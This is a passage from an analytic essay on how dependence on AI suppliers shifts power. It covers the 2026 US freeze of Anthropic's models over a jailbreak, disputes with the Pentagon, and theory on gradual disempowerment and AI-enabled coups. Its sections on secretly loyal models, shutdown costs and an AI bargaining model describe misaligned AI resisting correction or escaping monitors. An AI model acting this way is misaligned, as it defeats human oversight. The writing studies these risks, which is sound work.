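Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get round some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic and has invested $13 billion in it. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon took its findings to Anthropic first. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials, and at least five other companies also raised concerns. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security.

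On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take them down. The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable stopped responding at 9:59 p.m., according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who had set his computer to send it a message every minute.

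#### Was the order justified?

The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood the concern to be the Amazon jailbreak, which it described as little more than asking Fable to read some software and fix the flaws. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a clear process set out in law.

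*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable had found several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. Anthropic had given her the report and had an obvious interest in playing it down, but other researchers could repeat the comparison with weaker models.

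A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing it. An official said that Mythos was more capable than any other model and that any model at its level should go through the administration. This explains why the government might single out Anthropic even if the jailbreak was minor, but not why officials raised no objection before the release, if they had heard about it as often as Anthropic's source claimed. OpenAI's accidental break-in the following month made it harder to dismiss the worry about what such models could do to computer networks.

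#### Who lost access, and who got it back first

The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost the models too. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers whose tools stopped working without warning. But Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few of them can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's older models kept running, and Willison received an error message with an instruction to use one of them. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders asked the government in a letter to lift the controls, because the order had taken away a tool for finding and repairing software flaws.

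The British government asked for an exemption. According to The Next Web, a source close to Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one.

American institutions regained access first. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 of them, including large companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports. Their foreign employees could use it too. Foreign governments and companies had to wait, and Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available worldwide again on 1 July.

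In exchange, Anthropic had to promise to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on rules for future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan notes that the department kept the right to restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

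When Fable came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When the filter blocks a request, an older model answers it instead, and the user receives a notice. A programmer in Lyon could therefore get a weaker model's answer because of a negotiation in Washington. This is a small, openly declared case of a government changing what a model does for customers around the world.

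On 26 June, OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request, without being ordered to, and limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department cleared the model for public release on 9 July. One of Axios' sources had predicted this outcome after the Anthropic order, describing "a de-facto licensing regime" in which companies would not cross the White House.

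#### How much the episode proves

The order gave the US government leverage over Anthropic, and the government obtained promises from the company. There is no sign that it demanded anything from Britain or any other country whose people lost access. One member of the House of Lords argued that there was "no sinister or hidden agenda" and that American companies had lost the model too. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the United States would use AI to coerce its allies. But it shows that the United States can cut off its allies in a dispute that doesn't involve them, and that a close ally's objections may not change the decision.

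Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the episode partly reassuring but thought American leverage over the whole supply chain could be significant. The events support both views. The controls lasted 18 days, older models kept working, and the US government agreed to a negotiated settlement. But the government used only its authority over one company's two newest models. An order covering cloud services would also stop older models and any open-weight models that foreign institutions run on American clouds, and an order covering chips would limit those institutions' ability to move elsewhere.

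American customers' losses may also have helped to shorten the cut-off. Anthropic would not have had to disable the models for Americans if it had been able to tell them from foreigners. If suppliers learn to check nationality within hours, a future order could affect only foreigners, and it might last longer because fewer American companies would complain.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic's terms

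Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over what the military could do with Claude. The two had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

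When the talks failed, the department declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in letters dated 3 March 2026. The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work. The government had never applied it to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). It more often applies the label to companies it suspects of links to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

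Both sides reasonably feared dependence. An army that builds its planning around Claude gives Anthropic some influence over what the army can do. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that "operational control" belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). Anthropic feared that without written limits it would have no say over uses it considered dangerous. A lawyer for Anthropic argued that the department could simply not buy the model if it didn't meet the department's needs (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

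Refusing to buy from Anthropic would have protected the military from the company's conditions. The department's response was unusual because the label also restricted what other companies could use for defence work, which put pressure on Anthropic through customers who had no part in the dispute.

The department's motive is still disputed. Anthropic says the government punished it for disagreeing, while the government says it acted to protect national security. Each side has won a ruling in court. The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two places. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "illegal and baseless" and "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S.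 appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had enough grounds to see a security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the judges saw the facts differently.

A supplier's conditions constrain a powerful customer much less. The Pentagon had contracts with several other AI companies and could do without Anthropic, though with some difficulty. It could also use the law against the company. A hospital that dislikes its supplier's terms can complain or look elsewhere, but it can't forbid other companies to do business with that supplier.

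### The Criminal Court prosecutor's email

In February 2025, Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court over its investigations of Americans and of Israel, and named its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, as a target. Such sanctions generally prohibit American companies from providing services to the person named. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Court staff said Microsoft had cancelled the account.

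Microsoft denied that it had stopped or suspended its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the court's sanctioned official. Both statements can be true, because an institution can keep its service while one person loses an account. Nobody disputes that Khan was disconnected, but it remains unclear whether Microsoft cut him off, the court did so to protect its own service, or the two agreed on it.

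The case shows another way for a government to use a supplier, although it involved email rather than AI. The US government restricted a customer, rather than a product as it did in June 2026, and it did not need to tell Microsoft to change any service. The effect was narrow, since the court's other staff kept their accounts, but the target was an independent prosecutor whose investigations the US government opposed. A government could use AI in the same way. If a court's judges prepared their cases with an American AI system, sanctions on three of them might slow a trial even if the system itself was never interrupted.

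In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed for the German government.

### What restrains suppliers and governments

Suppliers fear losing customers. On 30 April 2025, after the sanctions on Khan but before the reports about the email account, Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. European politicians were then openly discussing whether to leave American clouds. The promise doesn't guarantee that the service would keep running during the case, but a lawsuit would make an order slower and more embarrassing to carry out.

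A government doesn't lose those sales itself, although the companies that do can complain to it. The five senators who wrote about access to AI models warned that if American models could become unavailable without notice, customers would avoid building them into important work and might choose Chinese ones. As evidence, they noted that the share price of a Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the June order, though this reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show how many customers left.

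#### Courts

Courts can force a government to give reasons, but they are slow, so an institution that needs its AI back within a week can't rely on a lawsuit. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June order, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown described the suit as pending on 30 June, the day the department lifted the controls.

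Judges may also defer to the government on national security. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's label while it considered the case. MeriTalk reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's need to obtain AI during a conflict. A benefits agency in another country would have an even harder time. It might not be able to bring a case in an American court at all, and if it could, the court might give little weight to the harm to the agency's claimants.

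#### Retaliation

Retaliation works best for those who already have power. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic for setting terms, but the International Criminal Court cannot close a market to a supplier, and it buys too little to threaten one by taking its business elsewhere. Britain could do both, but it lobbied instead during the June cut-off. That was probably sensible, because retaliating against American technology companies might have damaged services its own institutions depended on, and the controls lasted only 18 days. A longer or more deliberate cut-off would make retaliation more likely, although a country with few substitutes would still have more to lose.

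#### Substitutes

Every open use of this power gives others a reason to escape it. Farrell and Newman write that China reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips after the United States moved to exclude China's ZTE from global supply chains in 2018. They add that allies threaten American power more than rivals do, because allies are the most likely to control important hubs or to be able to build their own. The British and European calls for domestic AI after the June order fit this prediction, but building a working model takes years.

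An institution that needs a substitute soon has to know how much worse it would be. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* reports two estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The US government's AI testing centre estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models released about two months earlier. A benefits agency could tolerate an eight-month lag more easily than a bank under attack could, but both would have to consider whether a Chinese model might contain hidden weaknesses and whether they would be exchanging one foreign government's influence for another's.

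Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network as long as staying does them less harm than leaving would. A government or supplier that wants to keep its power therefore has a reason to use it rarely, slightly or secretly. A supplier that cut off the benefits agency could expect lawsuits, newspaper stories and a search for its replacement, but if it made the AI 2% more likely to refuse a claim, the agency would probably renew the contract.

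## What happens when institutions no longer need people

An AI supplier has power over an agency that can't work without it. Workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials have likewise long had power over the governments and firms that needed them, because they could refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to release money, and a general strike stopped the city's transport and electricity. The coup collapsed in less than a week.

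When a benefits agency replaces its caseworkers with AI, it depends more on its supplier and less on its caseworkers. If enough institutions do this, the power to bring a country to a halt could pass from workers to suppliers. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that large AI companies might become able to launch "the equivalent of national strikes on countries" by denying them access. Carvalho presents this as part of an unlikely but catastrophic scenario.

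### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep enough people healthy, skilled and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, and suspect that for states it matters even more than elections do.

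About 60% of national income in the United States goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms sell the coffee people like because people have money to spend on it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Similarly, a state that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, one that needs a motivated army has a reason to give its citizens rights, and even a dictator needs guards, who might disobey.

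If AI did most of this work, these reasons would weaken without anyone planning it. Competition would push firms and governments to keep handing work to AI, and young people would have less reason to spend years learning a job that AI would soon do. Companies that profit from AI could then use the money to lobby for looser rules, so people who had lost economic influence would lose political influence too.

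Governments could respond by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. This might keep people comfortable, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state at the same time as the state stopped depending on their taxes. A benefits agency that now pays a minority of the population would pay nearly everyone, and few recipients could pressure the government by going on strike.

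Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people grow richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces or what governments do. In the more severe one, AI-run operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't meet their basic needs. The milder outcome requires far fewer assumptions, since it could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

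History supports the argument only in part, because being needed seems to help people mainly when they can withhold what they provide. Slaveholders depended completely on the people they enslaved but did not treat them well, because anyone who refused to work risked violence or death. After the Black Death made labour scarce in the fourteenth century, many English peasants won higher wages and more freedom, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened serfdom.

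Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners and on people too ill to work, whose labour they don't need. This suggests that votes and sympathy matter a lot. However, pensioners have working relatives and live in states that still need most of their citizens. Nobody has seen how a state treats its people when it needs almost none of them, so the central claim is hard to test.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegating work to AI does not by itself establish a lasting loss of human power, because people may keep the authority to decide, the ability to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. But an agency that has lost its skilled staff may be unable to use its legal authority to replace its AI.

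### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group might seize power deliberately. Anyone who wanted to seize a country used to need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. In August 1991, for example, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed. A group that commanded enough AI systems would need the cooperation of fewer people.

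Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally. Someone at an AI developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the army might deploy it without knowing. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to an AI far better than any other at hacking, planning and designing weapons. Secret loyalty is more dangerous when dependence is concentrated, because the army, the police and the courts might all use the same model.

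AI could also make coups harder. A developer could train a model to refuse illegal orders, and the model might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. But if every unit uses that model, whoever can retrain it can remove the refusal from every unit at once. To do the same in a human army, they would have to win over or replace each soldier.

A supplier can also refuse, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, but a government can turn to other suppliers. A supplier's refusal is therefore a weaker check than a mass refusal by soldiers, whom a government can't quickly replace.

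Armies still need people for most physical work, so a coup carried out almost entirely by AI remains a forecast. But even partial automation could make a coup easier. If a plot that once needed 10,000 willing soldiers needed only 500, the plotters could choose their most loyal supporters, and it would be less likely that someone revealed the plan.

### What oil states suggest

Some governments already depend much less than others on their citizens' work. Political scientists call a state a "rentier state" when it gets much of its income from outside sources, such as foreign buyers of its oil. Its government can keep taxes low, buy support with public spending and pay for a large security force. A government whose main source of revenue was AI companies might be in a similar position.

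*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) analysed data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, using a democracy scale from 0 to 10. After allowing for income, religion, earlier levels of democracy and other factors, it estimated that a state as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose 1.5 points because of its oil. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This difference fits the view that governments treat people better when they need them, because farming employs many people and usually brings the government little direct income.

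Oil did less harm to democracy in richer countries. In Ross's model, a new oil field producing $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. This is mildly reassuring about AI, because rich countries have been among the first to adopt it.

These results come largely from comparing different countries, and oil states may differ from others in unmeasured ways. Researchers can address this by comparing each country with its own past. When Ross did this, he reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, focused on such comparisons, using data going back as far as 1800, and found no systematic tendency for oil and other minerals to hinder democracy.

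Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments in the developing world nationalised their oil industries and began to receive income that had gone to foreign companies. Their result also held when they compared each country with its own past.

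If that explanation is correct, much depends on who gets the income from AI. A government that can tax the largest AI companies might come to resemble an oil state, while one whose institutions rent AI from abroad might lose tax revenue from wages and gain little in return. The second government would still need revenue from its people, but they would have less income to tax.

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil output had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic, though some would probably have become more democratic anyway. Fifteen years after the peak, democracy scores had risen by about nine percentage points relative to the general trend among these countries. Government revenue fell soon after the peak and pro-democracy protests increased, as the theory predicts, but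 Andersen and colleagues were cautious about inferring a cause.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that oil helps autocrats stay in power. Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and called this finding robust. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson find that scholars still disagree about whether oil harms democracy in general, but that there is substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule. Earlier institutions seem to make a difference. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found signs of harm to democracy when they did not account for earlier institutions that had promoted democracy. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll report that a huge oil discovery in Guyana has not transformed politics in the way resource-curse theory suggests.

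A long-established democracy therefore has some reason to expect that it could become rich from AI and remain a democracy, as Norway did with oil. But even the richest oil state needs people to staff its ministries, police and army. AI could reduce that need too, so the experience of oil states may understate the danger. Oil fields also run dry eventually, and the government then needs its taxpayers again, whereas AI may produce income indefinitely.

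### When switching AI off costs too much

In all these cases, the people who own or command the AI hold the power. An AI system would hold power itself if it pursued its own goals and institutions depended on it too much to switch it off. It wouldn't have to resist shutdown, because the people in charge might choose not to use a working off switch.

Suppose the benefits agency in the earlier example suspects that its AI is pursuing a goal its developers never intended. If the suspicion is right, leaving the AI on will do £1 billion of harm. Switching it off will delay claims, and each week that a claim waits costs £100. If the managers simply compare expected costs, they should switch it off when:

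probability that the suspicion is right > cost of switching off ÷ harm from leaving it on

An agency that needs 12 weeks to replace its AI builds up 5.76 million claim-weeks of waiting, which costs £576 million. Its managers would switch the AI off only if they thought there was at least a 58% chance that it was dangerous. If a substitute were ready within one week, the waiting would cost £4 million, and they would switch the AI off at a 0.4% chance. The unprepared agency's managers would therefore keep running an AI that they thought had a 50% chance of being dangerous, and they might be right to do so.

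The calculation counts only the wait before the replacement starts, so it understates the harm of switching off. Managers may also ignore harm outside their agency, because people will blame them for late payments but not for that harm.

If 50 agencies use the same model, a fault in it threatens all of them. An agency that switched it off alone could borrow staff or computing from the others, but if all 50 switched it off at once, they would all be short of both. The US order of June 2026 was an easy test, because few institutions yet depended on the models it withdrew. Switching off a model that hospitals had used for five years would be much harder.

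### A model of people and AI needing each other

Some people hope that AI will treat humans well because it will need them. The philosopher Mohseni (2026) examines this hope with a mathematical model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. The model assigns preferences to AI, meaning only that an AI behaves as if it had them. Mohseni makes no claim about whether it has an inner life.

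People and the AI divide one unit of resources. The model uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$ | People's share of the resources; the AI gets $1 - x$ |
| $s$ | How productive resources are in human hands: 1 before AI, more with it |
| $\kappa$ | The AI's capability, or how far it advances its goal with each unit of resources |
| $\theta$ | The AI's independence, or the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without people |
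| $\bar{x}$ | The share that sustains human work, institutions and infrastructure |
| $x_h$ | The share that restores people's former welfare |
| $\alpha$ | Alignment, or the weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1 |

In the model's worked examples, human welfare is:

$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx}$$

Before AI, people had all the resources ($s = 1$), so their welfare was $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.63. AI makes resources more productive, so people can reach the same welfare with a smaller share. They do so when $sx = 1$, so $x_h = 1/s$.

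If people receive a share $x$ of the resources that is at least $\bar{x}$, the AI achieves $\kappa(1 - x)$ of its goal. If they receive less, human work breaks down and the AI achieves only $\theta$ times as much. Without people, it would have all the resources but only a fraction $\theta$ of its productivity, so it would achieve $\kappa\theta$.

Now suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all, so that $\alpha = 0$. It gains from cooperating only if $\kappa(1 - x)$ is greater than $\kappa\theta$, which simplifies to $x < 1 - \theta$. People gain only if $x$ is greater than $x_h$, and their work continues only if $x$ is at least $\bar{x}$. A division that leaves both sides better off therefore exists only if:

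$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h)$$

Whether an AI has a reason to pay people depends on whether it needs their work, not on how capable it is. A highly capable AI that can't maintain its own power stations may still have to pay people well, while a much less capable one that needs nobody has no reason to pay them anything.

If $s = 4$, people need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before. If the share that sustains their work is 0.1, the larger of the two shares is 0.25, and the AI's independence must be below 0.75. The table shows the most that such an AI could give people without doing worse than it would alone:

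| The AI's independence | Largest share for people | Their welfare, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 152% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 126% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 52% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

Today's AI is close to the top of this table because people still build its chips, run its power stations and repair its data centres. Mohseni assumes, without proof, that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. Robots that could run the whole supply chain for computing would be the clearest sign that this assumption was coming true.

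### Why people might accept a bad bargain

Even if a good division exists, the two sides may agree on a worse one. How much each side can get from a bargain depends on what would happen if the talks failed, and that outcome may be much worse for people than life before AI. Mohseni uses $\delta$ for the fraction of their former welfare that people would lose if the talks failed. The losses could come from fighting or from an AI outbidding people for land and energy.

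The model chooses the division that makes this product as large as possible:

$$(u_H - d_H)^{1-p}\,(u_A - d_A)^{p}$$

Here $u_H$ and $u_A$ are what people and the AI get from the agreement, and $d_H$ and $d_A$ are what they get without one. The AI's bargaining power, $p$, lies between 0 and 1 and stands for advantages such as patience and speed.

With the same numbers as before, suppose people would lose half their former welfare if the talks failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer the share of 0.1 that keeps them working, which would leave them with 52% of their former welfare. They would be better off accepting, because refusing would leave them with 50%. This would happen even if the AI depended on people completely and could give them far more.

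Mohseni tested more than 16,000 combinations of parameter values and found that an AI that didn't care about people could have made a mutually beneficial deal in 62% of them. The bargaining led to such a deal in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges tested and are not estimates of how likely either outcome is in the real world.

A benefits agency can get into a similar position with its supplier. If it has lost its skilled staff, refusing the supplier's terms would leave it worse off than it was before it bought any AI. It may therefore willingly sign a contract that leaves it worse off than if it had never bought AI.

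People might foresee this and stop AI development while they still could. Both sides might have gained from continuing, but an AI that needs people today can't credibly promise to keep paying them once it no longer needs them. A binding commitment would solve the problem if people obtained it while they still had something to bargain with, and if it held against a system that might later outwit whoever enforced it.

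### Threats and alignment

People can also influence an AI by being able to harm it. Mohseni writes $\gamma$ for the damage people could do if the talks failed, as a fraction of what the AI could achieve with all the resources and full productivity. For people to end up better off than before, they need at least:

$$x_h < 1 - \theta + \gamma$$

If the AI is fully independent and $s = 4$, people must be able to destroy more than a quarter of what it could achieve. That gets harder as the AI becomes more capable. Damage equal to 30% of an AI's output would be 3% if its output grew tenfold. The relationship would also no longer be mutualism, because the AI would do better without people.

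Shutting down data centres is an obvious way to do such damage. But if hospitals and power grids run on the same data centres, people would suffer too, so the threat may not be believable. A fallback makes it more believable because people could carry it out and survive.

If the AI neither needs people nor fears them, their welfare depends on its alignment. Mohseni calculates that the weight it gives to human welfare must then be at least:

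$$\frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b_H}$$

where $b_H$ is people's former welfare of 0.63. With $s = 4$, this comes to 0.28 when the AI's capability is 1, 0.80 when it is 10 and 0.98 when it is 100. The numbers themselves depend on arbitrary units. The rise towards 1, which is perfect alignment, depends on the assumption that a more capable AI always has more use for extra resources. When Mohseni repeated the 16,000 tests without that assumption, none of them required a weight of 0.9 or more.

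Alignment may also be hard to preserve once many AI systems compete. If an aligned system leaves people a quarter of its resources while a misaligned one keeps everything, the misaligned one grows faster. Misaligned systems will then spread unless the expected penalty is at least a quarter of their resources. If monitors catch half of them and take 40% of the resources of those they catch, the expected penalty is only 20%, which is too low. Customers also penalise a misaligned system by abandoning it, so this check is lost when it is too hard to leave.

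### Which people would keep their leverage

AI might need human work for decades without needing any particular worker. If several identical groups can supply that work, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have got without a deal. Mohseni proves that this happens however badly the AI needs the work. A million interchangeable caseworkers would therefore have little leverage unless they acted together. Emerson gave the same reason for forming coalitions.

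A small group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, would do much better than everyone else. In one calculation, Mohseni gives such control to 5% of the population. Even if the AI isn't aligned at all, this elite stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. For everyone else to be better off, the AI's alignment must be at least 0.81 even when its independence is only 0.5.

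Most of that gap comes from other assumptions in the example. Mohseni gave the majority less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. When the two groups were equal in both respects, the majority needed no alignment at an independence of 0.5. A majority that could organise itself and survive a breakdown might therefore do nearly as well as the elite.

If AI has no goals of its own, the model still applies, but the other party is whoever controls the AI. Alignment in the model then means how much those people care about everyone else. A government might therefore keep full control of AI by controlling the chips, but most of its citizens could still be at its mercy.

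### Could people be safe without leverage?

#### People may stay needed

The economics writer Noah Smith, whose argument Mohseni discusses, thinks people could have well-paid work even if AI is better at everything, because the total amount of computing is limited. Suppose an hour of computing can either process 20 benefit claims or do £2,000 worth of drug research. Using it on claims gives up £100 worth of research per claim, so it makes sense to pay a caseworker up to £100 to process each one instead.

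The argument is sound as long as computing stays scarce. If an hour of computing fell to £10, the caseworker's work on a claim would be worth only 50p. There would still be jobs, but nobody could live on the wages. Smith acknowledges a worse exception, in which energy could be turned into more computing and it might be profitable to starve people to build more AI. In Mohseni's model, people likewise have to contribute more than the share they need to maintain their standard of living.

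Some work may keep its value because people want a person to do it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects humans to have a lasting advantage over AI because people are interested in other people. Patients may prefer a human nurse, and defendants a human judge. But patients need money to pay the nurse, so this preference protects people only if they still own something or earn income elsewhere.

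#### Law and property may protect them

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live on what they own in a world run by AI, as pensioners do now even though few employers need them. He hopes AI systems would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. AI systems that broke those laws to rob people might then put their own property at risk.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property. An AI that can earn more by continuing to trade with people has a reason not to attack them. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which might not need anything from people or be threatened by them.

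Mohseni replies that trade can't restrain an AI once people have nothing to sell that it needs. Somebody would then have to enforce the law against it. If other AI systems do so, people depend on those systems being aligned. If the AI obeys the law because of how its developers built it, that is a form of alignment.

This reply is correct, but it relies on a broad definition. If an AI respects property because other AI systems would punish it for theft, neither it nor the others need to care about people. Maintaining such a balance might be easier than making every system care about human welfare, but the balance could fail if the AI systems agreed to make an exception for human property.

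#### An AI that doesn't need people may leave them alone

In *Consider Granting AIs Freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. If people mainly want goods and services, a very productive AI would give up little by satisfying them. Mohseni agrees that people would remain as well off as before if the AI could get all it wanted without taking anything they had.

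An AI with a limited goal, such as running a payments system well, might use a tiny fraction of the world's energy and then stop. One with an unlimited goal could always find a use for more land, energy and materials, and it could buy or take them without hating anyone. American farmers didn't hate horses, but the country's population of horses and mules fell by more than half after tractors and cars replaced them.

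People may also want the ability to correct an AI, which is harder to provide than food or housing. An AI with a goal of its own has a reason to resist correction, since people might change the goal. In Mohseni's model, the more likely people are to use their control to correct the AI, the more aligned the AI has to be to let them keep that control. An AI with modest goals could feed everyone well and still refuse to let them change how it ran their hospitals.

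## When dependence leads to resentment

People can be well served by the systems they depend on and still resent having no say over them. Emerson expected the weaker party in an unequal relationship to look for relief, and resentment often prompts them to start. But dependence doesn't always cause resentment. Most households need their water company every day and give it little thought until the bill doubles or the tap runs dry.

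### Three grievances behind anger at AI

Suppose a benefits agency replaces most of its caseworkers with AI. A caseworker who is laid off loses income. A claimant who wants a person to hear their case can't refuse AI, because the agency no longer offers that option. A taxpayer who has a good job and never claims benefits may still object to a few companies owning something every agency now needs.

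All of them might say they were angry about AI, but they want different things:

| Grievance | What might ease it | What would leave it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Losing income to AI | A new job, or payments that replace the wages | A right to have a person review decisions |
| Being unable to refuse AI | A human alternative that works about as well | Money |
| Seeing others own what everyone needs | A share in the ownership, or a say in how the owners use it | A more accurate model |

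People may object to a few people owning AI mainly because it makes those owners very rich. A heavy tax on AI profits might satisfy them, but it would not satisfy people who object to the owners deciding how AI works.

A government that misreads the grievance can make it worse, for example by responding to anger about lost control with a monthly payment to everyone. In *The AI curse*, Holmes (2026), a law professor at New York University, warns that a society living on stipends from wealth that most people "neither own nor govern" could maintain its consumption but lose much of its citizenship.

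The Bloomberg columnist Adrian Wooldridge gives a similar list of reasons economic revolutions cause anger: they disrupt established ways of doing things, make a few people extremely rich and take away others' sense of agency. He thinks lost agency is the largest problem with AI, and gives the example of a job applicant rejected by an algorithm. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed more than a thousand machines between 1811 and 1817, also had mixed grievances. Weavers complained that their skills were losing value and that they were losing control of their lives, so compensation for lost wages would have met only part of their complaint.

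### Why help can feel like an insult

People may resent AI suppliers for their help, even though the suppliers mostly offer institutions something useful. In 1982 the psychologists Fisher, Nadler and Whitcher-Alagna reviewed research on how people react to aid. They argued that a recipient can take help as a sign that somebody cares, or as a sign of being unable to cope alone. Recipients who feel supported tend to be content and to make less effort to become self-reliant. Those who feel threatened tend to think worse of themselves and of the helper, and to try harder to manage without help. Resentment can therefore be useful, because a hospital whose doctors dislike needing an AI may be more likely to keep a way to work without it.

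How people react to help also depends on who gives it. Fisher and Nadler found in *The Effect of Similarity Between Donor and Recipient* that help from a similar person lowered people's self-esteem and confidence, while help from someone unlike them raised both. In *Effect of donor resources on recipient self esteem and self help*, they found that people saw themselves less positively after help from a donor with plenty of resources, and tended to do more to help themselves.

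These findings have mixed implications for AI. Software is very unlike the person using it, so a caseworker may find its help easier to accept than a colleague's. But the company behind it has far more money and expertise than the agency, so the minister might resent the supplier even if the caseworker is fond of the tool. Neither experiment involved AI, so this is only a guess.

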